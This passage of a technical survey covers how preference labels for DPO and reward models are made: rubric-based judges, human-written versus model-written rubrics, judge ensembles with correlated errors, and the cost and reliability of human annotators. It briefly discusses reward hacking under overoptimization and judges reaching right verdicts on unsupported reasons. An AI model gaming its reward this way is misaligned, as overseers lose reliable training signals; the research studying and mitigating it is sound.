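RubricRM, Rubric-ARM and Rubric-ARROW all write their criteria before reading the answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, argue that a preference often depends on a few differences that only become clear when the answers are side by side. Their judge, RightDiff, works through four stages in one response:

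1. It lists the differences between the answers, with a quotation from each, and marks every difference as material or immaterial. Length and decorative formatting are immaterial unless the prompt asks for them.
2. It turns the material differences into a short rubric.
3. It compares the answers on each criterion and records a winner or a tie.
4. It weighs these results and names the better answer.

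A judge that has seen both answers could produce criteria that fit a choice it has already made. To discourage this, Chen and colleagues built the training examples with a much larger model, which wrote each rubric from only the prompt and the list of differences. They discarded examples whose verdict contradicted the original preference label or whose quotations didn't match the answers, and used the material differences and criteria in the rest as reference evidence for reinforcement learning.

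The reward in that stage is zero for a wrong verdict. For a correct verdict, it is the share of the reference evidence that the judge found. If the reference has four items and the judge makes six claims, only the first four claims count, and each can match only one item. If the matches score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the reward is 2.0 / 4 = 0.5. Without the limit on claims, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

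Chen and colleagues also trained a variant whose reward depended only on the verdict. They counted how often each version reached the right verdict without evidence that matched the reference.

| Training of the 8B judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Unsupported but right, main test | Unsupported but right, HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% | 10.8% |
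| Plus reward for the verdict only | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% | 22.5% |
| Plus reward for verdict and evidence | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% | 4.6% |

Rewarding only the verdict roughly doubled the rate of correct but unsupported verdicts. The exact percentages warrant caution, because a language model wrote the reference evidence and the paper doesn't state whether they are shares of all verdicts or only of correct ones. A bad reason doesn't harm DPO when the label is right, but a judge that relies on length or formatting will make systematic errors on other pairs. The verdict-only variant's lower score on RM-Bench, which tests for such shortcuts, suggests that this happened.

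RightDiff's accuracy doesn't clearly favor rubrics over ordinary reward models. Averaged across the two benchmarks, its 8B version beat every open model in Chen and colleagues' comparison, but they left out Skywork-Reward-V2, whose 8B version scores about ten points higher on RewardBench without generating any text. Unlike Skywork-Reward-V2, RightDiff writes an explanation that a developer can inspect when its labels look wrong.

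### Why do detailed criteria help in one study and hurt in another?

The worst-performing setup in AIR and RLCF's checklist method both break a judgment into questions specific to the prompt. But in RLCF, a much larger model wrote the questions after reading drafts, and the judge scored one answer on one item at a time instead of scoring two whole answers together. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results.

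The quality of the criteria is one likely cause. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on the difficult pairs in JudgeBench and on human preferences from Chatbot Arena.

| Criteria given to the judge | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, Arena | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
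| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Refined (best version) | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Criteria written from the prompt alone made both judges much less accurate. Adding sample answers recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the resulting criteria beat having no rubric in only one of the four tests. The refined version also starts from sample answers. It splits any criterion that more than two of the eight samples satisfy, because such a criterion barely separates them. It then removes duplicates and any criterion that favours a weak model's answer over a stronger model's. Finally, it reduces the weight of criteria that tend to agree, so that several versions of the same point don't dominate the score. Even with equal weights, the refined criteria beat having no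 rubric in all four tests, so most of the gain came from choosing better criteria.

Accuracy also depends on how the judge applies the rubric. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite apply them, without training either model. Averaged over ten benchmarks, accuracy was 64.9% with no rubric, 71.3% when the judge used the rubric to compare two answers, and 42.1% when it scored each answer separately on yes/no items. With Qwen3 8B in both roles, the two methods were much closer, at 58.9% for comparison and 57.3% for separate scoring.

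These figures seem to contradict Tripathi and colleagues, who found that direct comparison makes judges more sensitive to superficial differences. But 42.1% is so low that ties probably account for much of the shortfall. Ties lower a judge's benchmark score but do less harm in DPO, where the developer drops the tied pairs.

None of these studies isolates the cause. To do so, researchers would have to give the same judge the same rubric, once for an overall comparison and once for separate item scores, and train a policy on each set of labels. Until then, AIR's result is a reason to avoid adding generic guidelines to a prompt, but not to avoid checklists written from real answers.

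### How good are model-written rubrics?

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built *RubricBench* to compare model-written criteria with human ones. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers, selected to be hard. In many pairs, the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Expert annotators wrote two to ten yes/no criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers. Zhang and colleagues then tested seven judges with no rubric, with a rubric the judge wrote itself, and with the human rubric. The table shows five of the judges.

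| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

All seven judges did better with their own rubrics than with none, but human-written rubrics added another 22 to 28 points. The judges were therefore much better at applying good criteria than at writing them. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell slightly when it sampled 32 rubrics instead of four, so more computation didn't help. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two human-written criteria per instruction, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric of its own. The gap between human-written and self-written rubrics is probably smaller on ordinary pairs, where the better answer is easier to recognise.

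Zhang and colleagues also matched individual criteria against the human ones. The five rubric-writing methods they tested recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched no human one. An unmatched criterion may be valid, but it can distract from what matters. For example, one user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that had assumed 3%.

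Model-written rubrics are particularly weak on safety. With its own rubrics, Gemini 3 Flash judged only 25.3% of RubricBench's safety pairs correctly, compared with 91.3% with human rubrics. A rubric written from a harmful request can easily list what the user asked for, and a proper refusal then fails every item. RLCF's checklist scores were also weak on safety, getting 71.4% of RewardBench's safety pairs right, compared with 90.5% for ArmoRM.

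Safety also explains conflicting results for two trained judges. Jiang and colleagues report that Rubric-ARROW beats RubricRM on average, but Chen and colleagues report the reverse. Chen and colleagues' tests include separate safety scores, on which Rubric-ARROW trails by about 18 to 20 points, although it leads on average in the other categories. A developer who labels pairs with a rubric therefore needs explicit criteria for refusals, or a different reward source for safety prompts.

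### Do experts judge better with a rubric?

Even a human-written rubric may leave out part of what an expert notices. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to evaluate answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, with instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs.

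The lawyers favoured the answer intended to be better 66.9% of the time when they compared answers directly and 54.2% of the time when they scored them with a rubric, counting ties as half. A direct comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes and a rubric score 4.7 minutes. The rubric did worse partly because about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. Eight AI models that repeated the task also did better with direct comparisons.

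Length accounts for much of this advantage. The better answers were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer in 300 further pairs and had some lawyers judge them. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the above-chance preference for better answers. Removing that share would reduce the 66.9% figure to about 56%, close to the rubric result, although length may have raised the rubric scores too. Some of the length effect may be legitimate, because a thorough legal answer often has to be longer. The study didn't train a policy on either kind of judgment, so it can't show which makes better preference data.

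### A rubric judge with 1.7 billion parameters

Checking one criterion is simpler than judging a whole answer, so a very small model might be able to do it. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with Qwen3 models on science questions. Each model read a question, an answer and one criterion, and decided whether the answer met that criterion. GPT-4o's verdicts served as the reference.

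The 1.7B model's written verdicts scored 0.443 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" cases. Comparing the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" gave 0.449. A probe on its internal activations scored 0.835, while the 8B model's written verdicts scored only 0.609. The probe still scored 0.805 when it was trained on labelled answers to 100 questions.

Xie and colleagues also used the probe as the reward source for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead of DPO. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and trains the model to make those that score above the group's average more likely. Training a 4-billion-parameter policy this way raised its rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643, compared with 0.594 when the 8B model's written verdicts supplied the reward. Judging took 2.3 hours with the probe, compared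 with 25 hours with the 8B judge. Labelling the 500 answers needed to train the probe cost about $2.43.

The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because GPT-4o both supplied the probe's training labels and graded the final policies, while the 8B judge was not trained on GPT-4o's verdicts. In a separate blind check, human reviewers preferred the probe-trained policy to the untrained one in 72 of 100 cases, but they did not compare it with the policy trained by the 8B judge.

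The results may only partly carry over to DPO. Larger probes agreed slightly better with GPT-4o but trained worse policies, with the 8B probe reaching only 0.506. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave many answers nearly the same extreme score, which left GRPO little to learn from. DPO uses only the order of the scores, so this should matter less. The 1.7B probe agreed with GPT-4o's ordering on 88.8% of the science pairs where GPT-4o gave the two answers different scores, so it is a plausible labeller for DPO, but Xie and colleagues did not train a policy that way.

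## Do several judges label better than one?

An ensemble combines several verdicts on the same pair into one label, using repeated samples from one judge, different judges, or several reward models. Repeated samples from one judge differ only through random sampling, so averaging them reduces that noise but leaves the judge's biases in place. Combining different judges or reward models can also reduce biases, but only those they don't share.

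### Rules for combining verdicts

Suppose three judges score two answers out of ten. Answer A gets 9, 9 and 3, and answer B gets 7, 8 and 8. The chosen answer depends on how the scores are combined, because A wins a majority vote but B has the higher average.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2 votes | 1 vote | A |
| Mean score | 7.0 | 7.7 | B |
| Lowest score | 3 | 7 | B |
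| Mean minus half the variance | 3.0 | 7.6 | B |
| Confidence-weighted mean | 8.3 | 7.6 | A |
| Unanimous pairs only | | | none (pair dropped) |

A majority vote does not account for how strongly the third judge objects to A, while under the mean that objection can outweigh two mild preferences. Under the lowest-score rule, one harsh score is enough to make an answer lose. The variance rule lowers an answer's score when the judges disagree about it.

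Confidence weighting also requires a measure of how sure each judge is. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington et al., 2026) calculates this from the probabilities that a judge assigns to the possible ratings. The judge's weight is 1 / (1 + variance of those ratings), so a judge that puts all its probability on one rating has a weight of 1. In the table, the first two judges are certain. The third has a variance of 3 for both answers, so its weight is 0.25 and its objection to A has little effect.

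Comparing or averaging raw scores from different sources requires a common scale. A plain mean of Skywork's and ArmoRM's scores would nearly always give the same ranking as Skywork alone, because the gaps between Skywork's scores are far larger. A developer can rescale the scores first or use a majority vote, which needs only each source's ranking.

### What shared errors do to a vote

If three judges are each right on 75% of pairs and err independently, all three are right with probability 0.75³ = 0.422, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.422. The majority is therefore right 84% of the time, and with nine such judges it would be right 95% of the time. If the judges all make the same errors, the majority is right 75% of the time, however many judges there are.

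Real judges fall somewhere between making identical errors and making independent ones. If the three judges behave like a single judge on 39% of pairs and err independently on the rest, the majority is right 0.39 × 75% + 0.61 × 84.4% = 81% of the time. In this simple model, 0.39 is also the correlation between two judges' errors.

Shared errors do more harm when only unanimous pairs are kept. Three independent judges would agree on 44% of pairs, and 96% of those labels would be right. With the 39% overlap, they agree on 66% of pairs, but only 84% of those labels are right. The filter keeps only the mistakes that all three judges make, which are more likely to reflect a common bias, such as a preference for length.

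Using several judges may not be worth the extra calls, even if their errors are independent. A majority vote of three such judges, each wrong 25% of the time, is wrong about 16% of the time. By the formula for robust DPO given earlier, labels with 25% random errors require 4 times as many pairs as clean labels, and labels with 16% errors require about 2.1 times as many. Replacing one clean label therefore takes 4 verdicts from a single judge, or about 6.3 from three voting judges. If prompts and answers are plentiful, labelling more pairs with one judge is the better use of judge calls. Voting makes more sense when prompts are scarce.

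### How much do judges' errors overlap?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The measure is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On 1,000 RewardBench pairs, φ was 0.44, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 2.0 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/φ, or 2.3.

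| Labels for the RewardBench pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority of nine judges | 92.7 |
| Votes weighted by each judge's measured accuracy | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 95.5 |
| Prediction for nine independent judges | 99.5 |

Kohli also used three sets of language-inference questions, each answered by 100 people. The panel beat its best member by 0.2 points on one set and lost by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the other two. On the first set, 9.1% of the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had erred independently. People often disagree on these questions too, so "wrong" here means only that the panel differed from the most common human answer.

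Comparing the panel with the best judge sets a high bar, because a developer needs trusted labels to identify the best judge. On the same set, the nine judges averaged 67.5% and the panel reached 72.0%. A panel can therefore be safer than picking one judge blindly.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. On the first inference set, the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap in errors between models that share a developer or an architecture, but also between accurate models. The judges on a panel of the strongest available models are therefore likely to fail on the same pairs.

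Larger panels have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. When several models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Similar training data is a likely cause. Language models learn from much of the same text, and later training often uses answers and labels from a few widely used models. Over 99% of the 40 million public preference pairs that Liu and colleagues gathered for Skywork-Reward-V2 contained prompts or answers written by language models.

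Their human review of the labels that reward models had kept or reversed suggests that different training data can help.

| Reward models making the decision | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork, 8B | 69% | 57% |
| Older Skywork, 27B | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| New model, trained on AI labels guided by human examples | 78% | 79% |
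| New model, trained only on human-checked labels | 84% | 88% |
| Both new models | 86% | 92% |

The two older models come from the same series, and combining them was no better than using the larger one alone. The two new models learned from different kinds of labels, and together they did better than either alone.

### Repeated samples from one judge

He and colleagues tested repeated sampling with DPO. They labeled each answer with either the judge's most probable score or the average of five randomly sampled scores. The policy trained on the averages scored 1.9 points lower than the one trained on the most probable scores. They suggest that sampling adds noise, but noise can't explain the whole loss. With unlimited samples, the average would approach the probability-weighted score described earlier, and the policy trained on that still scored 1.4 points lower, so more samples would probably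 recover only about half a point.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* averages 25 sampled scores for each checklist item. Sampling five scores instead cuts grading time by more than half and does little harm except on FollowBench. Sampling three saves only another eight hours. On FollowBench, policies trained with fewer than 25 scores per item did markedly worse on constraints about an answer's content or the situation it describes, which are often harder to judge than format.

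These results don't contradict AIR's, because the checklist experiments never included a single most probable score. They also show that sampling more scores can't make up for a vague question. When the same judge gave each answer 25 overall scores without a checklist, DPO on its labels lowered the policy's IFEval average from 77.3 to 75.2.

### Ensembles of reward models

Early work on ensembles aimed to limit reward hacking in reinforcement learning. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They used a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for the true preferences, and in some experiments they flipped 25% of its labels to imitate human disagreement. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model.

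Coste and colleagues first used the ensemble to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. With the lowest-score and variance rules, the true score never declined as the number of answers grew. When the labels were noisy, it eventually declined with the mean rule, because one model's large overestimate can still raise the average. In PPO, the lowest-score and variance rules reduced reward hacking but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the policy noticeably worse.

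Models that differ only in their random seed still share many errors. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) cites a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles work better when their members are pretrained separately, which takes far more computation. Even ordinary ensembles need extra memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out. *Scalable Ensembling* reduces both by giving one shared network several output layers, and it uses the lowest of their scores. However, sharing a network gives the members even more in common.

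The protection that several judges provide probably matters less in single-round DPO, where the policy can't search for answers that the reward model overrates. Picking the best of four or eight answers does favour overrated ones, but far less than picking the best of 12,500.

### Panels of judges

*Judging the Judges* used pairs of rubric judges as the reward for GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the previous section. Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B Base on medical prompts with the same rubrics throughout, then tested it on HealthBench, a medical benchmark also graded with rubrics.

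| Judges | How their ratings were used | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | mean | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | mean, disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | confidence-weighted | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | mean, disagreements dropped | 0.295 |
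| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | confidence-weighted, disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

Neither a plain mean nor confidence weighting was enough to beat the best single judge. The only two ensembles that beat it also dropped answers on which the two judges' ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale. In GRPO, a dropped answer is treated as average, so it has no effect on the update. Dropping answers did not always work, since the ensemble using plain ratings from DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini scored only 0.295.

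The best result, 0.364, held up when a model from another family regraded the answers, but it is sensitive to the choice of threshold. On a validation half of HealthBench, the same pair of judges produced scores of 0.235 with a threshold of 25%, 0.365 with 30% and 0.337 with 35%. These differences suggest that individual training runs vary considerably. On science questions, where each setup had five training runs, the ensemble led by 0.412 to 0.406, but the difference was not statistically significant.

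A developer using DPO would need to change the filter to drop pairs on which the judges prefer different answers, rather than those on which their ratings differ. In later runs with a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o mini rated 99.6% of the dropped answers higher than the other judge did, so the two judges differed mainly in strictness. A judge that is more lenient towards every answer may still rank them in the same order.

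Liu and colleagues compared Skywork-Reward-V2 with a much larger panel of all the language models that had helped label its training data. The panel averaged 86.0 on seven reward benchmarks, about the same as the standard 8-billion-parameter reward model (85.8) and below the experimental version (88.6). The panel was clearly better than the standard version at recognising correct answers, scoring 87.8 against 80.0 on JudgeBench, but somewhat worse on the five benchmarks that put more weight on preferences, style or safety. Part of the panel's strength may come from its best members, since the reasoning model o3-mini alone scored 86.2 on JudgeBench. A single small reward model can thus replace an expensive panel for most open-ended requests.

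Direct evidence for DPO is scarce. The checklist study and He et al. tested only repeated samples from one judge. *SP^2DPO* (2026) uses several language models as annotators, but to set β separately for each pair. This changes how strongly the policy fits a label, not which answer is labelled better. None of these studies compares training a policy on a panel's labels with training the same policy on the best member's labels for the same pairs.

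A developer can check for shared errors before paying for a panel. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes settled after about 200 questions, so a few hundred pairs with trusted labels should show whether the candidate judges mislabel the same pairs and which judge is best alone.

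## What do human labels add?

The trusted labels for checking a reward source usually come from people, and developers test most other reward sources against human preferences. But human labels cost far more than AI labels, careful people often disagree, and policies trained on human labels aren't always better.

### How people label a pair

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open collection of 40,476 human comparisons. The prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and two different models from a pool of 17 answered each one. Just under half the prompts are general requests. The rest cover science and engineering (12%), programming (22%) and languages other than English (20%). There were more than 6,400 annotators. Judging science answers required a relevant degree, judging code required experience as a software engineer, and judging answers in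 other languages required fluency. Annotators could search the web but not use a language model.

Three to five annotators independently scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and gave their reasons in a sentence or two. They could also mark a pair as having no valid answer, and a single such mark removed the pair. For every other pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three scores closest to each other. They dropped the pair if those three scores differed by more than 2, and otherwise rounded their average to a whole number.

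Suppose five annotators give +2, +2, +1, −1 and −2. The three closest scores are +2, +2 and +1. Their average, 1.67, rounds to +2, which becomes the pair's score in the dataset. The final score doesn't show that two of the five people preferred the other answer.

The published agreement rate, a weighted kappa of 0.89 (0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement), excludes outlying scores and the most disputed pairs. Without such filtering, people agree much less. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), human annotators agreed on 69% of pairs of summaries and 70% of pairs of helpful answers. ChatGPT agreed with people on 63% of the summary pairs and 72% of the helpful-answer pairs, so on helpful answers it matched people's choices about as often as another person did.

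Human labels can also be biased. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English part of their data and another on the multilingual part, which a different company's annotators labeled. When both answers were concise, each model preferred the correct one about 85% of the time. When the incorrect answer was longer, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell only to 78.3%. The prompts also differed, so the annotators may not be the cause.

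The instructions to annotators also matter. The guidelines for code included comments and coding style among the things to consider. A reward model trained only on the annotators' labels scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding pairs, where only correctness counts and guessing gives 50%.

### What a label costs

Published prices for crowd workers' labels are mostly below a dollar. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates 67 cents for a human comparison of two summaries and 6 cents for one by GPT-4. The human figure comes from a commercial rate of 11 cents per 50 words and leaves out the cost of training annotators. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, 2,000 human comparisons cost $720, or 36 cents each, while ChatGPT made about 50,000 for $100, or a fifth of a cent each.

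Having several people judge each pair multiplies the price. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports a wage of $18 an hour and a total of $1,000 for 2,000 comparisons and 4,000 ratings of single answers. That is 17 cents per judgment and, with four people judging each item, about 67 cents per item. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports a price of 6.3 yuan (roughly $0.90) for a pair judged by three annotators. Labelling nine answers to one prompt with GPT-3.5 cost at most 0.35 yuan.

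Specialists cost much more. The lawyers in the rubric study described earlier took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, or about $6 at an assumed $200 an hour. Wang and colleagues don't give a price for HelpSteer3-Preference. Even at 36 cents a judgment, the three scores kept for each pair would have cost about $44,000, and the true cost must be higher because many annotators were specialists and some scores were discarded.

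### Do human labels train better policies?

An older comparison seems to favour AI labels. In 2024, Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train their 13-billion-parameter model on each of 14 datasets. The table gives results for six of those datasets, with the average over six test categories.

| Preference data | Labelled by | Pairs | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
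| None (starting model) | | | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| HH-RLHF | people | 158,530 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | people | 9,270 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| AlpacaFarm | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm | people | 9,686 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | website users | 34,269 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

Chatbot Arena's average is low mainly because its safety score fell. If that score had stayed at 91.8, the average would have been 57.2, slightly above the starting model's. Ivison and colleagues infer that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. The votes may accurately record what those users liked, and training on them improved instruction following, but they conflicted with what the safety tests reward.

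These datasets differ in more than their labels, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the labeller. HH-RLHF, an early collection from the AI company Anthropic, contains answers from a few models that were weak by later standards. HelpSteer, like UltraFeedback, has separate ratings for several qualities, and it matched HH-RLHF with about a seventeenth as many pairs. How people labelled the answers may therefore have mattered as much as whether people or GPT-4 labelled them.

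The two AlpacaFarm datasets come closest to a fair comparison, although the GPT-4 set is twice as large. Their average scores differ by only 0.7 points. Training on either set changed the model's average score little, so the comparison could hardly have revealed a large difference between the labellers.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) ran a better-matched test in *RLTHF*. They trained Qwen2.5 3B with DPO on the same pairs with different labels. The pairs came from HH-RLHF and from TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each trained model's responses with those of the model before DPO on 4,000 test prompts.

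| Labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| People, as collected | 51.0 | 59.4 |
| People, after correction by a reward model | 55.7 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for selected pairs | 58.1 | 62.3 |

Training on the original human labels instead of GPT-4o's raised the win rate by 1.8 points on dialogue and 0.2 on summaries. With 4,000 prompts, the sampling error on such a difference is about 1.1 points, so neither gain is convincing. Xu and colleagues also trained a reward model on all the human labels, then reversed every label it contradicted, which was 25% of them for dialogue (HH-RLHF) and 20% for summaries (TL;DR). This raised the win rate on dialogue by 4.7 points, a larger gain than from replacing GPT-4o's labels with human ones. Random errors in the human labels had apparently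 cancelled out much of their advantage.

### When the labellers are unreliable

On harder tasks, people may make so many mistakes that DPO stops working. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) simulated this by having a small model supervise a larger one. In one setting, Gemma 2B wrote worked solutions to school mathematics problems, and Mistral 7B learned from them by supervised fine-tuning. A classifier built on Gemma 2B then compared Mistral 7B's answers to produce the labels for DPO.

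Supervised fine-tuning made the 7B model more accurate than its supervisor, but several rounds of DPO then added little or nothing. The same happened in mathematics, database queries and safe instruction following. In mathematics, DPO did improve the policy when the labels came from checking answers against the correct ones, so the unreliable labels caused the problem.

Ye and colleagues trace the failure to β, which sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. A weak penalty worked best when the labels were correct. When they were unreliable, a weak penalty let the policy learn the labeller's mistakes, while a strong one kept it close to a starting model that had already learned mistakes from the demonstrations. Keeping only the 15% of labels about which the classifier was most confident raised accuracy after one round of DPO from 32% to 36%. The main experiments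 already used this filter, and DPO still failed to improve the policy.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to repair the demonstrations:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the other half, so that it can't simply repeat mistakes it has memorised.
3. Ask the labeller to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration, and keep the preferred one. At most 15% of the demonstrations change in a round.
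4. Train the original pretrained model again on the revised demonstrations.

Each round starts from the pretrained model, so the new policy can differ greatly from the last one and doesn't inherit its errors. Refinement beat DPO in all four settings.

Ye and colleagues then replaced the small supervisor with people under time pressure. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations for a 70-billion-parameter model, and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain a random forest (a statistical method), described a real forest missing from maps. During refinement, another worker replaced that answer with the model's correct explanation.

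DPO did improve the policy with these workers' labels, so the evidence that it fails completely comes only from the simulated labellers. Gains were quick but soon levelled off under a weak penalty, and were slow under a strong one. Refinement still did better than DPO over the two rounds. Ye and colleagues note that the results resemble their simulations with poor demonstrations and reliable comparisons, which suggests that hurried people can still choose between two answers to an ordinary request.

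### Detecting careless annotators

It is hard to tell a careless annotator from one with unusual tastes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, use a simple model of carelessness. An annotator pays attention to a share η of the pairs and picks at random on the rest. If a share p of attentive people would prefer answer A, the annotator picks A with probability

ηp + (1 − η)/2.

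This is the same as flipping a share (1 − η)/2 of the labels at random. An annotator who pays attention to 80% of pairs therefore flips 10% of the labels. By the robust DPO formula, a developer would need about 1.6 times as many pairs to compensate.

The usual check on an annotator is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. But when the answers are close, even attentive people disagree. Suppose the annotator and the expert, when attentive, each choose the more popular answer 80% of the time. A fully attentive annotator then agrees with the expert on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. An annotator who is attentive on 80% of pairs and guesses on the rest agrees on 0.8 × 68% + 0.2 × 50% = 64.4%. To tell these two annotators apart with a 5% risk of each kind of error, the expert would have to label about 1,900 pairs.

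Liu, Wang and colleagues propose showing annotators some pairs twice and measuring how often they repeat their choice. If a fully attentive annotator does so on 95% of repeated pairs, the less attentive one does so on 86%. About 110 repeated pairs are enough to tell them apart, and no expert is needed. They also show that, as checks accumulate, pay that rises steadily with measured quality approaches the ideal contract faster than a fixed bonus for passing a threshold.

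The method detects random choices, not biased ones. Someone who always picks the longer answer without reading either would be perfectly consistent.

Chatbot companies can't ask ordinary users to judge the same pair twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, instead show users answers from two models of unequal strength. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often than chance. If attentive users choose it with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

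1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

Suppose μ is 0.9. A user who picks the stronger model in 45 of 50 comparisons has an estimated attentiveness (η) of 1, and one who picks it in 30 has an estimated η of 0.25. Fifty choices give only a rough estimate, so Cai and Li also estimate how attentiveness varies across all users and combine the two estimates. They need another source for μ, because fully attentive users with μ = 0.6 would pick the stronger model just as often as users with η = 0.2 and μ = 1. A few dozen expert labels are enough to estimate μ.

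Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 choices each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the rest were random. Keeping only the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the win rate of Qwen2.5 7B after DPO in all four settings, by one to six points. The largest gains were from 58% to 64% and from 67% to 73%. When the two answering models were equally strong, filtering brought no gain.

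Real users may be harder to sort into attentive and careless. The tests assume that all attentive users favour the stronger model equally often, so a careful user who prefers the weaker model's style would look careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping users when this assumption fails.

### Sending only some pairs to people

If an AI judge gets most pairs right, people only need to label the others. This approach gave the best results in the table for Qwen2.5 3B. Xu and colleagues have GPT-4o label every pair, train a reward model on those labels, and rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. Where it strongly disagrees, they reverse the label automatically. People label pairs from the next part of the ranking, where the reward model scores the two responses about equally or mildly disagrees with the label.

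The next reward model learns from these human labels, each repeated four times, and from the pairs on which the previous model agreed most strongly with GPT-4o. Training initially excludes the uncertain pairs in the middle. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model labels the whole dataset for DPO.

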